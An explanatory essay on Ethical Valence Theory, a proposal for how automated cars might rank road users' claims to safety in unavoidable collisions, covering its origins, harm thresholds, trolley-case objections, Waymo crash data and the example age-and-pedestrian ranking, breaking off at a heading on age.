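# Ethical valence: ranking road users' claims to safety when a self-driving car cannot avoid harm

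## What ethical valence is and what the ranking is for

Ethical Valence Theory is a proposal for how a self-driving car should choose between collisions when it can no longer avoid them all. According to the theory, everyone on the road has a moral claim to safety. Designers rank those claims in advance, and the software uses the ranking when it cannot protect everyone. The theory came out of a French research project involving philosophers, roboticists and social psychologists.

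The paper explains the idea with a case on a city street. An automated car carrying three people is heading towards a young pedestrian crossing the road. If the car continues straight, it hits the pedestrian. If it swerves left, it hits an oncoming car head-on, and if it swerves right, it hits a wall. Anything else the car can do ends in one of these three collisions.

An automated vehicle here is one whose software does all the driving in the conditions its makers built it for, with no human ready to take over. This is an unavoidable-harm situation because the software predicts that every manoeuvre open to the car will end in a harmful collision. Each person involved has a claim against the vehicle, meaning a moral reason why it should not harm them. The worse the harm would be, the stronger the claim. The pedestrian has no bodywork for protection and so has a strong claim against the car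 going straight on. The people in the oncoming car have a claim against the left swerve, and the occupants of the automated car have one against hitting the wall, so the car cannot satisfy every claim.

An ethical valence is a rank or weight that designers add to a person's claim to safety because of a feature they chose beforehand, such as being on foot. Sorting road users by valence produces a priority ranking. In the paper's street example, the pedestrian comes first, the people in the oncoming car second and the occupants of the automated car last.

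To choose a manoeuvre, the software needs the ranking, an estimate of how badly each manoeuvre would hurt each person, and a rule for balancing their claims. Since a manoeuvre may not go as planned, a person's expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome for that person, multiplied by its probability and added up. The pedestrian has some expected harm even when the software steers for the wall, because the car may fail to turn far enough. A collision counts as severe if the harm is above a level called the danger threshold. The moral profile is the rule for balancing the occupants' claims against the ranked claims of people outside. One profile might protect the pedestrian unless the occupants face severe harm, while another might protect the occupants unless someone ranked above them faces severe harm. Two cars with the same ranking but different profiles can therefore end up in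 different collisions in the same situation.

### Where the theory came from

The project was called AVEthics. Ebru Dogan of VEDECOM, a research institute in Versailles, coordinated it, and the other partners were a robotics laboratory and a philosophy group at two Paris universities. The French National Research Agency gave it 149,825 euros for three years from September 2016. In *Ethics policy for automated vehicles*, Dogan (2016) wrote that the project aimed to make recommendations for a "societally acceptable ethics policy" for dilemmas on the road. The philosophers would work out what kind of ethics suits a car, the roboticists would express it in numbers, and the psychologists would find out whether people accepted the result.

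Early work on ethical valence used the word "valence" in a different sense. In *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues took it from a 1938 study of driving by Gibson and Crooks, where it meant roughly how hazardous a possible action is in a given traffic situation. The project team proposed giving a numerical value to each entity around the car, which shifted the value from actions to the people and things they affect. They also wanted a special "self" value for the car, arguing that a vehicle carrying humans "may not share an ethics of self-sacrifice". Their proposal therefore already raised the question of how much weight the occupants should get.

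*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Katherine Evans, Nelson de Moura, Stéphane Chauvier, Raja Chatila and Dogan, set out the theory in full. All of them except Dogan went on to write a book chapter that revised it, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023). In the paper, a valence places a person in one of several ranked classes. In the chapter, it is a weight that can multiply the person's expected harm in a formula. With weights, a large enough harm to someone with a lower valence can outweigh a smaller harm to someone with a higher one, which a strict ranking would not allow.

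Evans and colleagues do not present any particular ranking as the right one. In a footnote to their 2020 paper, they call the work a "what if" study of how cars would behave if someone adopted the method, and they hope it will help legislators and regulators assess automated driving. Others have since worked on related ideas. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planning framework that ranks road users and lowers their collision risk in order, starting with the highest-ranked. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues for assessing risk from each road user's perspective as well as the vehicle's.

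### Claims carry the morality, valences carry the acceptability

Why have both claims and valences? A simpler design would use one or the other, and the 2020 paper contains an argument against each.

If designers took their rule straight from a moral theory, the public might find the cars' behaviour monstrous and be reluctant to ride in them or share the road with them. The philosopher Derek Leben calls such machines "morally superior robot villains". If the benefits of automated driving depend on wide adoption, a policy that puts people off would lose those benefits even if its theory were sound. But if designers simply copied public opinion, the cars would reproduce people's prejudices and selfishness along with their better judgement.

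Evans and colleagues respond by using claims to represent the moral reasons concerning harm and valences to represent what the public will accept. Claims are what philosophers call pro tanto reasons, meaning that each one counts for something but stronger reasons can outweigh it. This part of the theory borrows from "competing claims" models of fair distribution and from contractualism, the view that right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. Designers are supposed to use surveys and other empirical research to learn what the public will accept. Evans and colleagues compare a claim to a person's voice in the deliberation, and its valence to how loudly the vehicle hears that voice.

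In the street example, if the pedestrian and the occupants faced equally bad injuries, their claims would be equally strong and the valences would decide between them. If the pedestrian faced a bruise and the occupants faced death, the occupants would have a much stronger claim, but the valences would still favor the pedestrian. Separating claims from valences does not settle that conflict, so the moral profile has to.

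In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues warn against reading a valence as a popularity score. They want it to bring in considerations such as vulnerability, fairness or legal liability where comparing physical harm alone would give an unacceptable answer. But vulnerability is already part of the claim. A pedestrian's claim is strong because a car does more damage to an unprotected body, so giving the pedestrian a high valence for vulnerability counts the same fact twice. Evans and colleagues noticed a similar problem with age in 2020. Older people are more likely to die from a given impact, which strengthens their claim, while public attitudes to age might raise or lower their valence. Double counting is not always a mistake, but a designer who wants to defend it needs a reason for the valence other than the injury that the claim already measures.

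### The point at which valence decides

The 2023 chapter sets out a decision rule modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice. The car must keep to the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in the situation, for instance by mounting the pavement. Within those limits, the software looks for the manoeuvre that most reduces the largest expected harm, provided that everyone else stays below the danger threshold.

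Evans and colleagues write that the risk may be so high that no manoeuvre can bring "all the road users (or even one)" below the threshold. In that case, they say, each road user's valence can determine who has "the greatest need for a lower expected harm".

This covers two different situations. In the first, the car can keep some people safe but not others. Steering for the wall might bring the pedestrian below the threshold and leave the occupants above it, while going straight on would do the reverse, and the valence determines who is kept safe. In the second, every manoeuvre leaves everyone above the threshold, so the valence determines only whose severe harm is reduced the most.

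The sentence also leaves open how far the priority goes, such as whether software that ranks the pedestrian first should accept a much worse injury to the occupants for a very small improvement in the pedestrian's chances. The paper gives formulas for its utilitarian and egalitarian rules but none for this step, so whoever builds the car has to supply one.

### Who makes the moral judgement

The researchers deny that the car weighs road users' claims and reaches a verdict, although talk of claims on a vehicle can make it sound that way. At the start of the project, Dogan and colleagues called the car a "modular artificial moral agent", though they added that it has no sense of ethics. By 2023 the researchers rejected the idea flatly, and the later chapter dropped the label and argued against it.

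Evans and colleagues conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, although what machines do can have ethical effects. Computers run algorithms over symbols and numbers, and programmers and users give those symbols their meaning. Labelling an image "cat" does not give the machine any knowledge of cats. Values such as dignity are even harder to represent, because people draw on history, upbringing and an understanding of context when they deliberate about them, and nobody can reduce these to parameters.

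They illustrate the last point with an imaginary coffee machine that hands out coffee according to its program rather than for a coin. Observers discover that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but the people standing in front of it still see its behaviour as discrimination. They write that "machine ethics is not the ethics of the machine", so the remedy is for its makers to constrain the program. The same applies to an automated car, where the stakes are higher.

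Some philosophers will not accept the first step because they think understanding may be a matter of running the right program. The conclusion about responsibility does not depend on that step. The software applies whatever principle its designers implemented, without comparing it with others. In the city street example, someone ranked the pedestrian first long before the car got there. The designers, manufacturers and others behind the car's deployment must answer for that choice and cannot attribute it to the car.

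The French national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) took the same position in *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), an opinion it adopted unanimously in April of that year. Chatila was one of its two rapporteurs, according to IMT's *Conference Autonomous vehicles*. The committee objected even to the word "autonomous", because it suggests a machine that sets its own goals, and recommended that regulations refer to vehicles with automated driving instead. It listed several options for handling dilemmas, which a government could combine: keeping the vehicles out of certain urban areas, confining them to their own lanes, choosing the manoeuvre at random, writing explicit rules into law, or giving dilemmas no special treatment in the control software. A priority ranking is one way to carry out the explicit-rules option, but the committee did not conclude that designers must program one.

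### Structural and tactical ethics

The 2023 chapter separates two kinds of ethics to show why ordinary product safety and good corporate conduct do not cover the moral decisions that fall to people. Structural ethics concerns how people design and run the system. Under it, a manufacturer is wrong to hide the limits of its car, and a service provider is wrong to collect data about road users for vague purposes. Its principles include transparency, accountability and privacy.

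Tactical ethics concerns what the machine does when it cannot satisfy everyone's claim. Suppose the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, with a very thirsty customer in front of it and another person whose blood sugar is dangerously low. Structural ethics can require the machine's owner to be open about how it allocates sugar, but cannot determine who should get the last dose. To settle that, experts have to identify in advance which facts about a setting matter morally, then write a procedure that takes them into account. For cars, such a procedure might always put the safety of child pedestrians before the safety or comfort of passengers.

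The priority ranking belongs to tactical ethics, but the line between tactical and structural ethics is less clear than the definitions suggest. Evans and colleagues first assign regular driving wholly to structural ethics, because a car driving normally can satisfy everyone at once, for example by keeping a longer distance behind a cyclist. Later in the same chapter, they put valence weights into the formula for normal driving too. The car would then slow down for, or keep further away from, anyone whose claim ranks above its occupants'. The ranking would therefore affect everyday overtaking as well as rare crashes, and how designers draw it up would matter to many more people.

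A designer or regulator who wants to rank road users' claims to safety must first decide when harm counts as unavoidable, which means choosing a measure of harm and a danger threshold. They can then ask which differences between road users may count, what justifies the resulting order, and whether the public accepts it. Engineers can turn the ranking into a decision rule only after these questions are settled. Before any car uses the rule, they must also work out what it does in particular collisions and test it for failures.

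## Deciding when the ranking applies: measuring harm and setting the threshold

In the 2020 version of the theory, the ranking has no effect on normal driving. Evans and colleagues model the car's planning software as a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. The software describes the car by its position, direction, speed and steering angle. For each possible action, such as braking or steering slightly left, it has the probability of each state that might follow and a reward, a number that rates how good the step would be. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

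At each step, the software also checks every action against three duties:

- The car must not put its occupants' lives in harm's way.
- The car must not put other road users' lives in harm's way.
- The car must follow the traffic rules.

Ordinary planning continues as long as at least one action satisfies all three duties. When every action breaks at least one of them, the software switches to a separate procedure that uses harm and valence. The software represents vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and predicts a collision if an action would make two of them overlap. Evans and colleagues use three traffic rules suited to a straight road with a solid double line: stay out of the opposite lane, stay off the pavement and keep to the speed limit.

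Taken literally, this test includes cases where nobody needs to get hurt. Suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, but the opposite lane is empty. Every action breaks a duty, because going straight endangers the pedestrian and swerving crosses the solid line. Evans and colleagues put avoiding harm above the traffic code, provided that the car then returns to a safe state, so the car crosses the line and the ranking is not needed. Their 2023 chapter uses a narrower trigger. The software switches only when it predicts that all its actions lead to a collision.

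The chapter is stricter about the traffic code. Under its Rawlsian rule, the car must still obey the code after the switch. Evans and colleagues reason that if the car broke the code, whoever came off worse could challenge the manoeuvre as unfair, perhaps in court. If the street in the opening example had a solid centre line, the software would rule out swerving into the oncoming car before comparing anyone's injuries.

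Neither trigger depends on how bad the collision would be. A car boxed in at walking pace and about to touch one bumper or another meets the test, as does a car heading for a pedestrian at 50 km/h. Severity matters only later, when the software applies the danger threshold.

Designers also have to choose how likely a collision must be before the ranking applies. The test does not specify whether an emergency swerve with a 10% chance of hitting someone "leads to a collision". If any chance counts, the software will keep switching to the ranking in dense traffic, but if only near-certainty counts, it may switch too late to make much difference.

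### Valences in ordinary driving

The research team's original planner gave every collision the same fixed cost, whoever the car hit, because the team wanted to keep ethical evaluation out of normal driving. The 2023 chapter drops that separation. For a step without a collision, the software now calculates:

reward = driving performance + traffic-code cost + the sum, over all other road users, of (valence weight × proximity cost)

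Driving performance includes lane position and progress towards the destination. The proximity cost is always negative and becomes more negative as the car's path converges with the predicted path of another road user. If the step ends in a collision, the reward is the valence weight multiplied by a fixed collision cost.

Each road user's weight depends on how their valence compares with the occupants'. If a cyclist has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the software penalizes each close pass twice as heavily. Anyone ranked below the occupants gets a lower weight, so the software will accept passing closer to them. This method needs no trigger or danger threshold. The weights can also shift risk from one road user to another, since the extra room for a cyclist may come out of the gap to oncoming traffic.

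Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles distribute risk between road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone makes this explicit. If they are right, the original planner was not neutral, because equal weights also distribute risk. Evans and colleagues suggest setting the weights by fitting them to specially selected dilemmas before fitting the rest of the formula. The problem is that people's judgements about rare crashes would then determine how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist, and a weight that gives an acceptable answer in a crash may give an absurd passing distance.

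### From velocity to harm

Once the software has switched, it needs a number for how badly each collision would hurt each person. Both versions of the theory use the same formula:

harm = vulnerability constant × size of the change in velocity

The change in velocity, or delta-v, is the difference between a road user's velocity just before the collision and just after it. The software knows the first velocity and has to predict the second. For two vehicles, it uses the conservation of momentum and assumes that they move off together:

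(mass A × velocity A) + (mass B × velocity B) = (mass A + mass B) × shared final velocity

Suppose a 2,000 kg car and a 1,000 kg car collide head-on, each travelling at 10 m/s. The wreck moves at 3.3 m/s in the heavier car's original direction. The heavier car's velocity changes by 6.7 m/s and the lighter car's by 13.3 m/s, so the people in the lighter car undergo twice the change in velocity.

Evans and colleagues assume that a car hitting a pedestrian does not slow down and that the pedestrian ends up moving at the car's velocity, so the occupants' harm is zero. When the car hits a wall, its final velocity is zero, so the occupants' delta-v equals the car's speed at impact.

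The vulnerability constant is meant to put different kinds of collision on one scale. In 2020, Evans and colleagues calculated it as 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of severe injury at the given velocity difference, so the constant changes with speed. It is 1.1 when *p* is 10%, 2 when *p* is 50% and 10 when *p* is 90%.

The formula also fails to produce a common scale. According to the 2020 paper, an occupant has a 10% risk of severe injury at a delta-v of 10.56 m/s in a rear impact, but at only 5.56 m/s in an impact on the near side. The constant is 1.1 in both cases, so the formula gives harms of 11.7 and 6.2. Software that compares these numbers will treat one person as almost twice as badly off as the other, even though both have the same chance of severe injury. Evans and colleagues call the constant an imperfect approximation. They would rather have derived harm from injury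 probability curves, but open crash databases do not contain the impact velocities they needed.

The software calculates a person's expected harm by multiplying each of these harms by its probability and adding the results. In the 2020 model, most actions have an 80% chance of working as intended and a 10% chance of producing each of the two neighbouring results. If a swerve harms the pedestrian only when it falls short, and that harm is 12, the pedestrian's expected harm is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2. These probabilities are fixed and do not depend on how people nearby are moving. The model also assumes perfect knowledge of where everyone is, although real perception errors can mislead a planner that uses a ranking.

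In 2020, Evans and colleagues compared the danger threshold with the velocity difference in a collision. In 2023, they compared it with expected harm, which is the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. A certain harm of 1.2 has the same expected harm as a 10% chance of a harm of 12, though one might be a bruise and the other a death. A small chance of being killed can therefore fall below a threshold meant to identify severe harm.

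### What counts as severe

Researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 0 to 6. A person's MAIS is the highest AIS score among all their injuries, and MAIS3+ means that at least one injury scores 3 or more. The European Union uses MAIS3+ as its standard for serious road injuries. Evans and colleagues generally treat a collision as severe when it carries a 10% probability of a MAIS3+ injury, which gives them these thresholds:

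| Collision | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Vehicle, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, near side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, far side | 6.39 | 23 |

The pedestrian figure comes from a 2015 study by Kröyer, who used a different definition of severe injury. Kröyer squared the AIS scores of the three worst-injured parts of the body, added the squares and counted a total above 9 as severe. By this definition, a single grade 3 injury is not severe because it scores 9, but three grade 2 injuries to different parts of the body are, because they score 12. The pedestrian and vehicle thresholds therefore mark slightly different levels of harm.

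The vehicle figures come from *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016), which used American data on belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 in crashes without a rollover. The figures suit an ordinary driver better than the passengers of a driverless taxi, who may be children or pensioners and may sit in the back. The thresholds do not account for an occupant's posture or how well a particular car holds together. There is no threshold for cyclists or motorcyclists, although a ranking is likely to give them a class of their own.

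The 2020 paper's test also exaggerates the danger of hitting another car compared with the danger of hitting a wall. Crash researchers normally use delta-v for the change in one vehicle's velocity, but the paper compares the thresholds with the difference between the two parties' velocities before impact. The two quantities are the same for a wall and nearly the same for a pedestrian, but they differ for two moving cars. If two equally heavy cars meet head-on at a combined speed of 15 m/s, each changes velocity by 7.5 m/s, which is just below the frontal threshold, but the test uses 15 m/s and classes the collision as severe.

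The choice of measure makes a large difference. Jurewicz and colleagues put the critical impact speed for rear-end crashes at about 55 km/h, compared with 38 km/h in the table. Dean, Lubbe and colleagues (2023) found that both measures predicted injury to car occupants in head-on crashes between vehicles, but impact speed was not a significant predictor when a car hit a barrier or the side of another vehicle.

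### Newer injury data

Jurewicz and colleagues suggested a pedestrian threshold of about 20 km/h, lower than Kröyer's. A car that hits someone at 22 km/h would cause severe harm by their figure but not by the one in the table. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reviews British and American data in which about a third of severe pedestrian injuries happened at impact speeds below roughly 30 km/h. This share doesn't measure the risk of severe injury at those speeds, since low-speed collisions may be more common, but it does show that a car can seriously injure people at speeds close to the threshold.

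More recent work suggests that a single figure for pedestrians is too crude. Monfort and Mueller (2026), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes to estimate how injury risk depends on impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end together. Carrier Management (2024) reported when the study first came out that front-end height determines where the car strikes the body. This counts against using the same threshold for every car. The vehicle's weight matters little because even a small car vastly outweighs a person, which supports the assumption that the car does not slow down when it hits a pedestrian.

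Bonnet height is one of the easier problems to fix, because the manufacturer knows it and can set the pedestrian threshold to match. The sensors don't have to recognise anything new. Age is harder, because the car would have to estimate a pedestrian's age to allow for older people's greater risk. Monfort and Mueller included only people aged 16 or over, so a designer who wanted to rank child pedestrians highest would have to set the threshold for children using data on adults.

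The 10% criterion comes from road planning. Lawton's *Survivable Speeds* describes work by the Road Safety Foundation, a British organisation, to find the speeds at which 10% of collisions of each type are fatal or serious. The foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) bases safe speeds for different types of road on what the human body can tolerate. Planners apply such figures to thousands of future collisions among people they know nothing about, whereas an automated car would apply the same figure to one person, whose own risk at that speed could be far above the average. Even in planning, researchers use different injury thresholds. Dean and colleagues used MAIS2+, which includes moderate injuries, because they were working towards a road system with no deaths or lifelong injuries.

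### A small change in speed can reverse the choice

Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall at the same speed, and its moral profile protects the pedestrian unless the occupants face severe harm. At 7.7 m/s, hitting the wall falls just below the frontal threshold, so the car hits the wall, but at 7.8 m/s it falls just above, so the car hits the pedestrian. This difference of less than half a kilometre per hour barely changes the occupants' risk from the wall, but it takes the pedestrian from being nearly safe to facing a serious risk. The pedestrian also loses protection at higher speeds, when they need it more.

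Under a profile that protects the occupants unless the pedestrian faces severe harm, the choice reverses in the other direction at 6.94 m/s. The car hits the pedestrian below that speed and the wall above it. In the 2020 paper's own example, halving the car's speed reverses the choice under both profiles.

There are still good reasons to have a threshold. Many people would accept that an occupant should risk a sore neck to save a pedestrian's life, but not that the occupant should die. A threshold limits the harm the rule can impose on one person. It also prevents many small harms from outweighing a large one, as enough bruises could outweigh a death if software simply added harms together. A regulator can also publish a threshold and check whether a car complies with it.

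The case for a continuous scale starts from the theory's own premise that claims get stronger as the harm gets worse. A cut-off ignores much of this variation, because it counts both a 1% risk and a 9% risk as "not severe", and both an 11% risk and a 90% risk as "severe".

Pickering and Burnham illustrate one possible graded scale with a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or some pedestrians. They estimate the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple, and the pedestrians' injuries from impact speed. The car is modelled on a 2010 Toyota Yaris and designed to crumple by up to 0.59 m before the damage reaches the cabin. Two curves convert crumpling and speed into harm scores on a common scale, and the car steers towards the option with the lower total. A small change in speed changes each score only slightly, so it can change the decision only when the two totals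 are already close.

A graded scale requires someone to decide how much vehicle damage counts as equal to a pedestrian's injuries, and a rule based on total harm can still sacrifice one person to spare several others. A designer can keep the benefit of a limit without the sudden reversal by using a graded scale for most collisions and capping the harm the rule may impose on anyone. The cap could take effect gradually, over a range of speeds at least as wide as the likely error in the car's estimates.

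### Whether forced choices arise

All of this matters only if cars sometimes face such choices, and *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that they may not. It discusses trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone must choose who gets hurt and knows exactly what each choice will do. For a car to face such a case, it must be unable to avoid a collision but have enough control to choose between collisions, and the paper argues that these conditions rarely occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it cannot choose. If they are working and the car is moving slowly, it may be able to choose, but hitting a wall would only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill them. If the car is moving fast enough for hitting the wall to kill the passenger, it probably has too little control to choose.

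Himmelreich offers this as a worry and accepts that engineers would have to settle it. It is a better objection to trolley cases than to a priority ranking. The slow case fails as a trolley case because the two sides face unequal harms. But a car that can choose between injuring its passenger and killing a pedestrian still needs a rule, and the theory's claims and danger thresholds are meant to handle such unequal harms.

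*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that the car's best emergency stop is always the best response, so the dilemma never arises. There is some physical support for this, because tyres have limited grip and a car that uses some of it to steer has less left for braking. But a straight stop only minimises the speed at impact, and injury also depends on what the car hits. Under the 2020 thresholds, a collision at 7.5 m/s is severe if the car hits a pedestrian but not if it hits a wall.

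Braking may also come too late to make much difference. In one of Pickering and Burnham's simulations, the car is travelling at 20 m/s with the obstacle 10 m ahead. It brakes at 5 m/s² and hits the obstacle at 17.3 m/s about half a second later. Braking at 8 m/s² would only reduce the impact speed to 15.5 m/s. One planning step in the 2020 paper's simulation lasts half a second, so software working at that pace would make one decision before impact.

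In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) believe that forced choices will happen because cars are heavy and fast, and people around them change direction without warning. In their example, a truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five people in it. The car can stay on course, or it can swerve onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers cannot take over in time, so Nyholm and Smids conclude that people must program a response beforehand and that failing to do so would be irresponsible.

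They still deny that trolley cases are a good guide to what the response should be. Groups of people program cars in advance and can take many facts into account, while the person in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot. Trolley cases also leave out legal and moral responsibility, and they treat outcomes as certain, whereas a car can only estimate how likely each one is.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies to both papers. Keeling thinks forced choices are plausible and gives the example of a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a bridge, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. Keeling's main point, which holds even if such cases never happen, is that an imaginary case can reveal that something matters morally, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die, and that it will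 then matter in messier cases too. Similarly, the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave, even though no real gas fits it exactly. On risk, Keeling answers that nobody can work out an expected value without first deciding what is valuable, and that trolley cases help with that decision.

These replies defend trolley cases as a way of thinking about ethics, but they give less support to software that applies a ranking just before a crash. Keeling concedes that there is a decisive objection to using trolley cases as inputs to what he calls collision optimisation algorithms. Such algorithms assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, and they rely on explicit rules that do not fit the way engineers usually build these systems. The 2020 version of the theory is vulnerable to this objection because it assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's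 position and switches to an explicit rule. The 2023 weights are less vulnerable because they can influence the car's driving well before anyone has to decide that a collision is unavoidable.

The objection that forced choices are rare is weaker, and Himmelreich rejects it. Rare situations will still occur over a long enough period, and the car's software will do something when they do. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reports Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, one forced choice in every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is assumed, and crash records are the obvious place to look for the actual one.

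### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published crash data covering 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for where its cars drive most. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The figures for particular types of injury crash are:

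| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

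Good driving prevents most of the collisions in which a ranking could matter, but some still happen. Waymo's cars were in 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or about one every 11 million miles. In 41% of its reported crashes that involved only vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. A trigger for the ranking that ignored severity could apply even to these trivial crashes.

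The data cannot show how many of the crashes were forced choices, because a crash count does not record what else the car could have done. To find out, an investigator would have to reconstruct the last few seconds from the car's sensor logs and work out where every other manoeuvre would have led. The published figures also leave out freeways, where speeds are higher, and do not record who was at fault. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

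Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, so forced choices that led to an injury happened at most about once every 1.5 million miles. They may have been far rarer. At Schwartz's supposed rate of one in 12 billion miles, Waymo's whole record would have about a 2% chance of containing even one. A record with no forced choices would therefore be compatible with 1,000 a year worldwide.

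The figures also don't show whether Waymo's software gives some road users priority. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. A ranking could produce these differences, but so could software that gave everyone equal weight, because motorcycles are faster than pedestrians and meet cars in different ways.

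## Choosing which differences between road users may count

Evans and colleagues illustrate their theory with a ranking based on two differences between people: their age, and whether they are on foot or in a vehicle. This gives six classes, with A the highest:

| Class | Age | Road user |
|---|---|---|
| A | Young (0–18) | Pedestrian |
| B | Old (65+) | Pedestrian |
| C | Young (0–18) | Vehicle passenger |
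| D | Old (65+) | Vehicle passenger |
| E | Adult (18–65) | Pedestrian |
| F | Adult (18–65) | Vehicle passenger |

The ranking considers age first. Every young or old person comes before every adult, and pedestrians come before passengers only within each of those two groups, the young and old together and the adults. An adult pedestrian therefore ranks fifth out of six, below a child or a pensioner in a car, even though the passenger is protected by a steel body and airbags. The street example does not show this because its pedestrian is young.

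Evans and colleagues based the ranking on survey evidence that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, meaning those more exposed to injury. The ranking has some flaws. The age bands overlap, so an 18-year-old fits two classes. A pedestrian drops from first to fifth on becoming an adult and returns to second at 65. Cyclists and motorcyclists have no class. "Vehicle passenger" covers the automated car's own occupants as well as people in other vehicles, so when two cars are involved, their order depends on who is in them.

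### Comparing groups

When people travel or stand together, Evans and colleagues favor the group with "the larger number of users with a high classification". In their example, a car carrying a C and a D outranks a car carrying a C and an F. In the street example, the automated car carries a C and two Fs, and the oncoming car carries a C and a D. The oncoming car therefore ranks higher, even though it carries fewer people.

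There are at least two ways to program this rule. The software could compare groups class by class from the top, so that the group with more As wins, then the group with more Bs if the As are equal, and so on. Or it could count the people in certain "high" classes and compare the totals. If A to D count as high, both methods rank the oncoming car above the automated car, but only the class-by-class method ranks the lone pedestrian first, as Evans and colleagues do. Comparing totals puts the oncoming car first because it carries two people from the high classes. If one car carries a single child and another carries four pensioners, comparing class by class favours the child's car, while comparing totals favours the pensioners' car. Under either method, one pensioner in a car outranks any number of adults on foot.

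Ranking groups also fits badly with the theory's foundations. Evans and colleagues adopt contractualism's restriction that moral reasons must concern single individuals, and they use it to rule out adding claims together. Basing valences on the number of people in a group brings addition back. They could reply that the software counts only the valences and keeps the claims separate. But it would still protect one person better than another because of who happened to be sitting next to them.

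### Road-user type and physical exposure

Evans and colleagues set no firm limits on what may go into a valence. They mention height, gender, income, occupation, health and whether an adult is pushing a pushchair as possible features. More detail would let the car follow public opinion more closely. But the car must be able to sense each feature, and a feature may count injury that the claim already measures. People may also change their behaviour once they know that a feature counts.

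Road-user type is the easiest feature to sense. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, already requires the software to detect and respond to pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, and people using scooters or wheelchairs. Some people are still hard to classify, such as someone wheeling a bicycle or climbing out of a car. A separate class for wheelchair users would also amount to ranking people by disability, which a designer could avoid by treating wheelchair users as pedestrians.

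Ranking road users by type counts harm twice if pedestrians rank highly only because they are vulnerable. It adds a separate consideration if the designer has another reason, such as the lower danger that people on foot bring to the road. Favouring pedestrians also rewards walking, but hardly anyone would decide to walk to work because of how a car might treat them in a very rare crash.

A designer could instead rank people directly by physical exposure, meaning how little physical protection they have. The car could estimate this roughly from the type and size of each vehicle. But this is the clearest case of double counting of any feature, and it would put people at a disadvantage for buying well-protected cars. That may not always be bad. Evans and colleagues cite research showing that SUVs protect their own passengers but are more dangerous to other vehicles, and a regulator might be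 happy to discourage people from buying them.

### Goodall's helmet case

Noah Goodall, a researcher on automated driving, devised a case that shows how counting a difference between road users can reward the wrong behaviour. An automated car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably cause less harm, but the car would be targeting riders who protect themselves. If riders learned of this, some might stop wearing helmets and make the roads more dangerous overall.

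If the car instead hits the rider without a helmet, it injures the person likely to suffer most. Where the law requires helmets, the car would also appear to punish that rider for breaking it. Evans and colleagues call this an uncomfortable form of "technological paternalism".

If cars chose to hit riders with helmets over riders without them, this would probably have little effect on whether people wear helmets. A helmet protects its wearer in every kind of crash, and almost none of those crashes involve a car choosing between two riders. Even if nobody's behaviour changed, it would still be unfair for the car to hit the careful rider because that rider took a precaution that made a crash less harmful.

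If the designer left helmets out of the ranking, the car would still hit the rider wearing one. Both riders would have the same valence, so the software would compare their claims, and the rider without a helmet would have the stronger claim because they would be hurt worse. To treat the riders alike, the designer would also have to leave helmets out of the injury estimate, knowingly making it less accurate. Evans and colleagues accept that it might be wise to ignore helmets for this reason, despite their clear effect on the claim. They also suggest that surveys could settle the question by asking people which policy they find acceptable.

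The reasoning in the helmet case therefore applies to any feature that affects injury. Removing such a feature from the ranking stops designers from adding a preference based on it, but the feature can still determine who gets hit.

### Age

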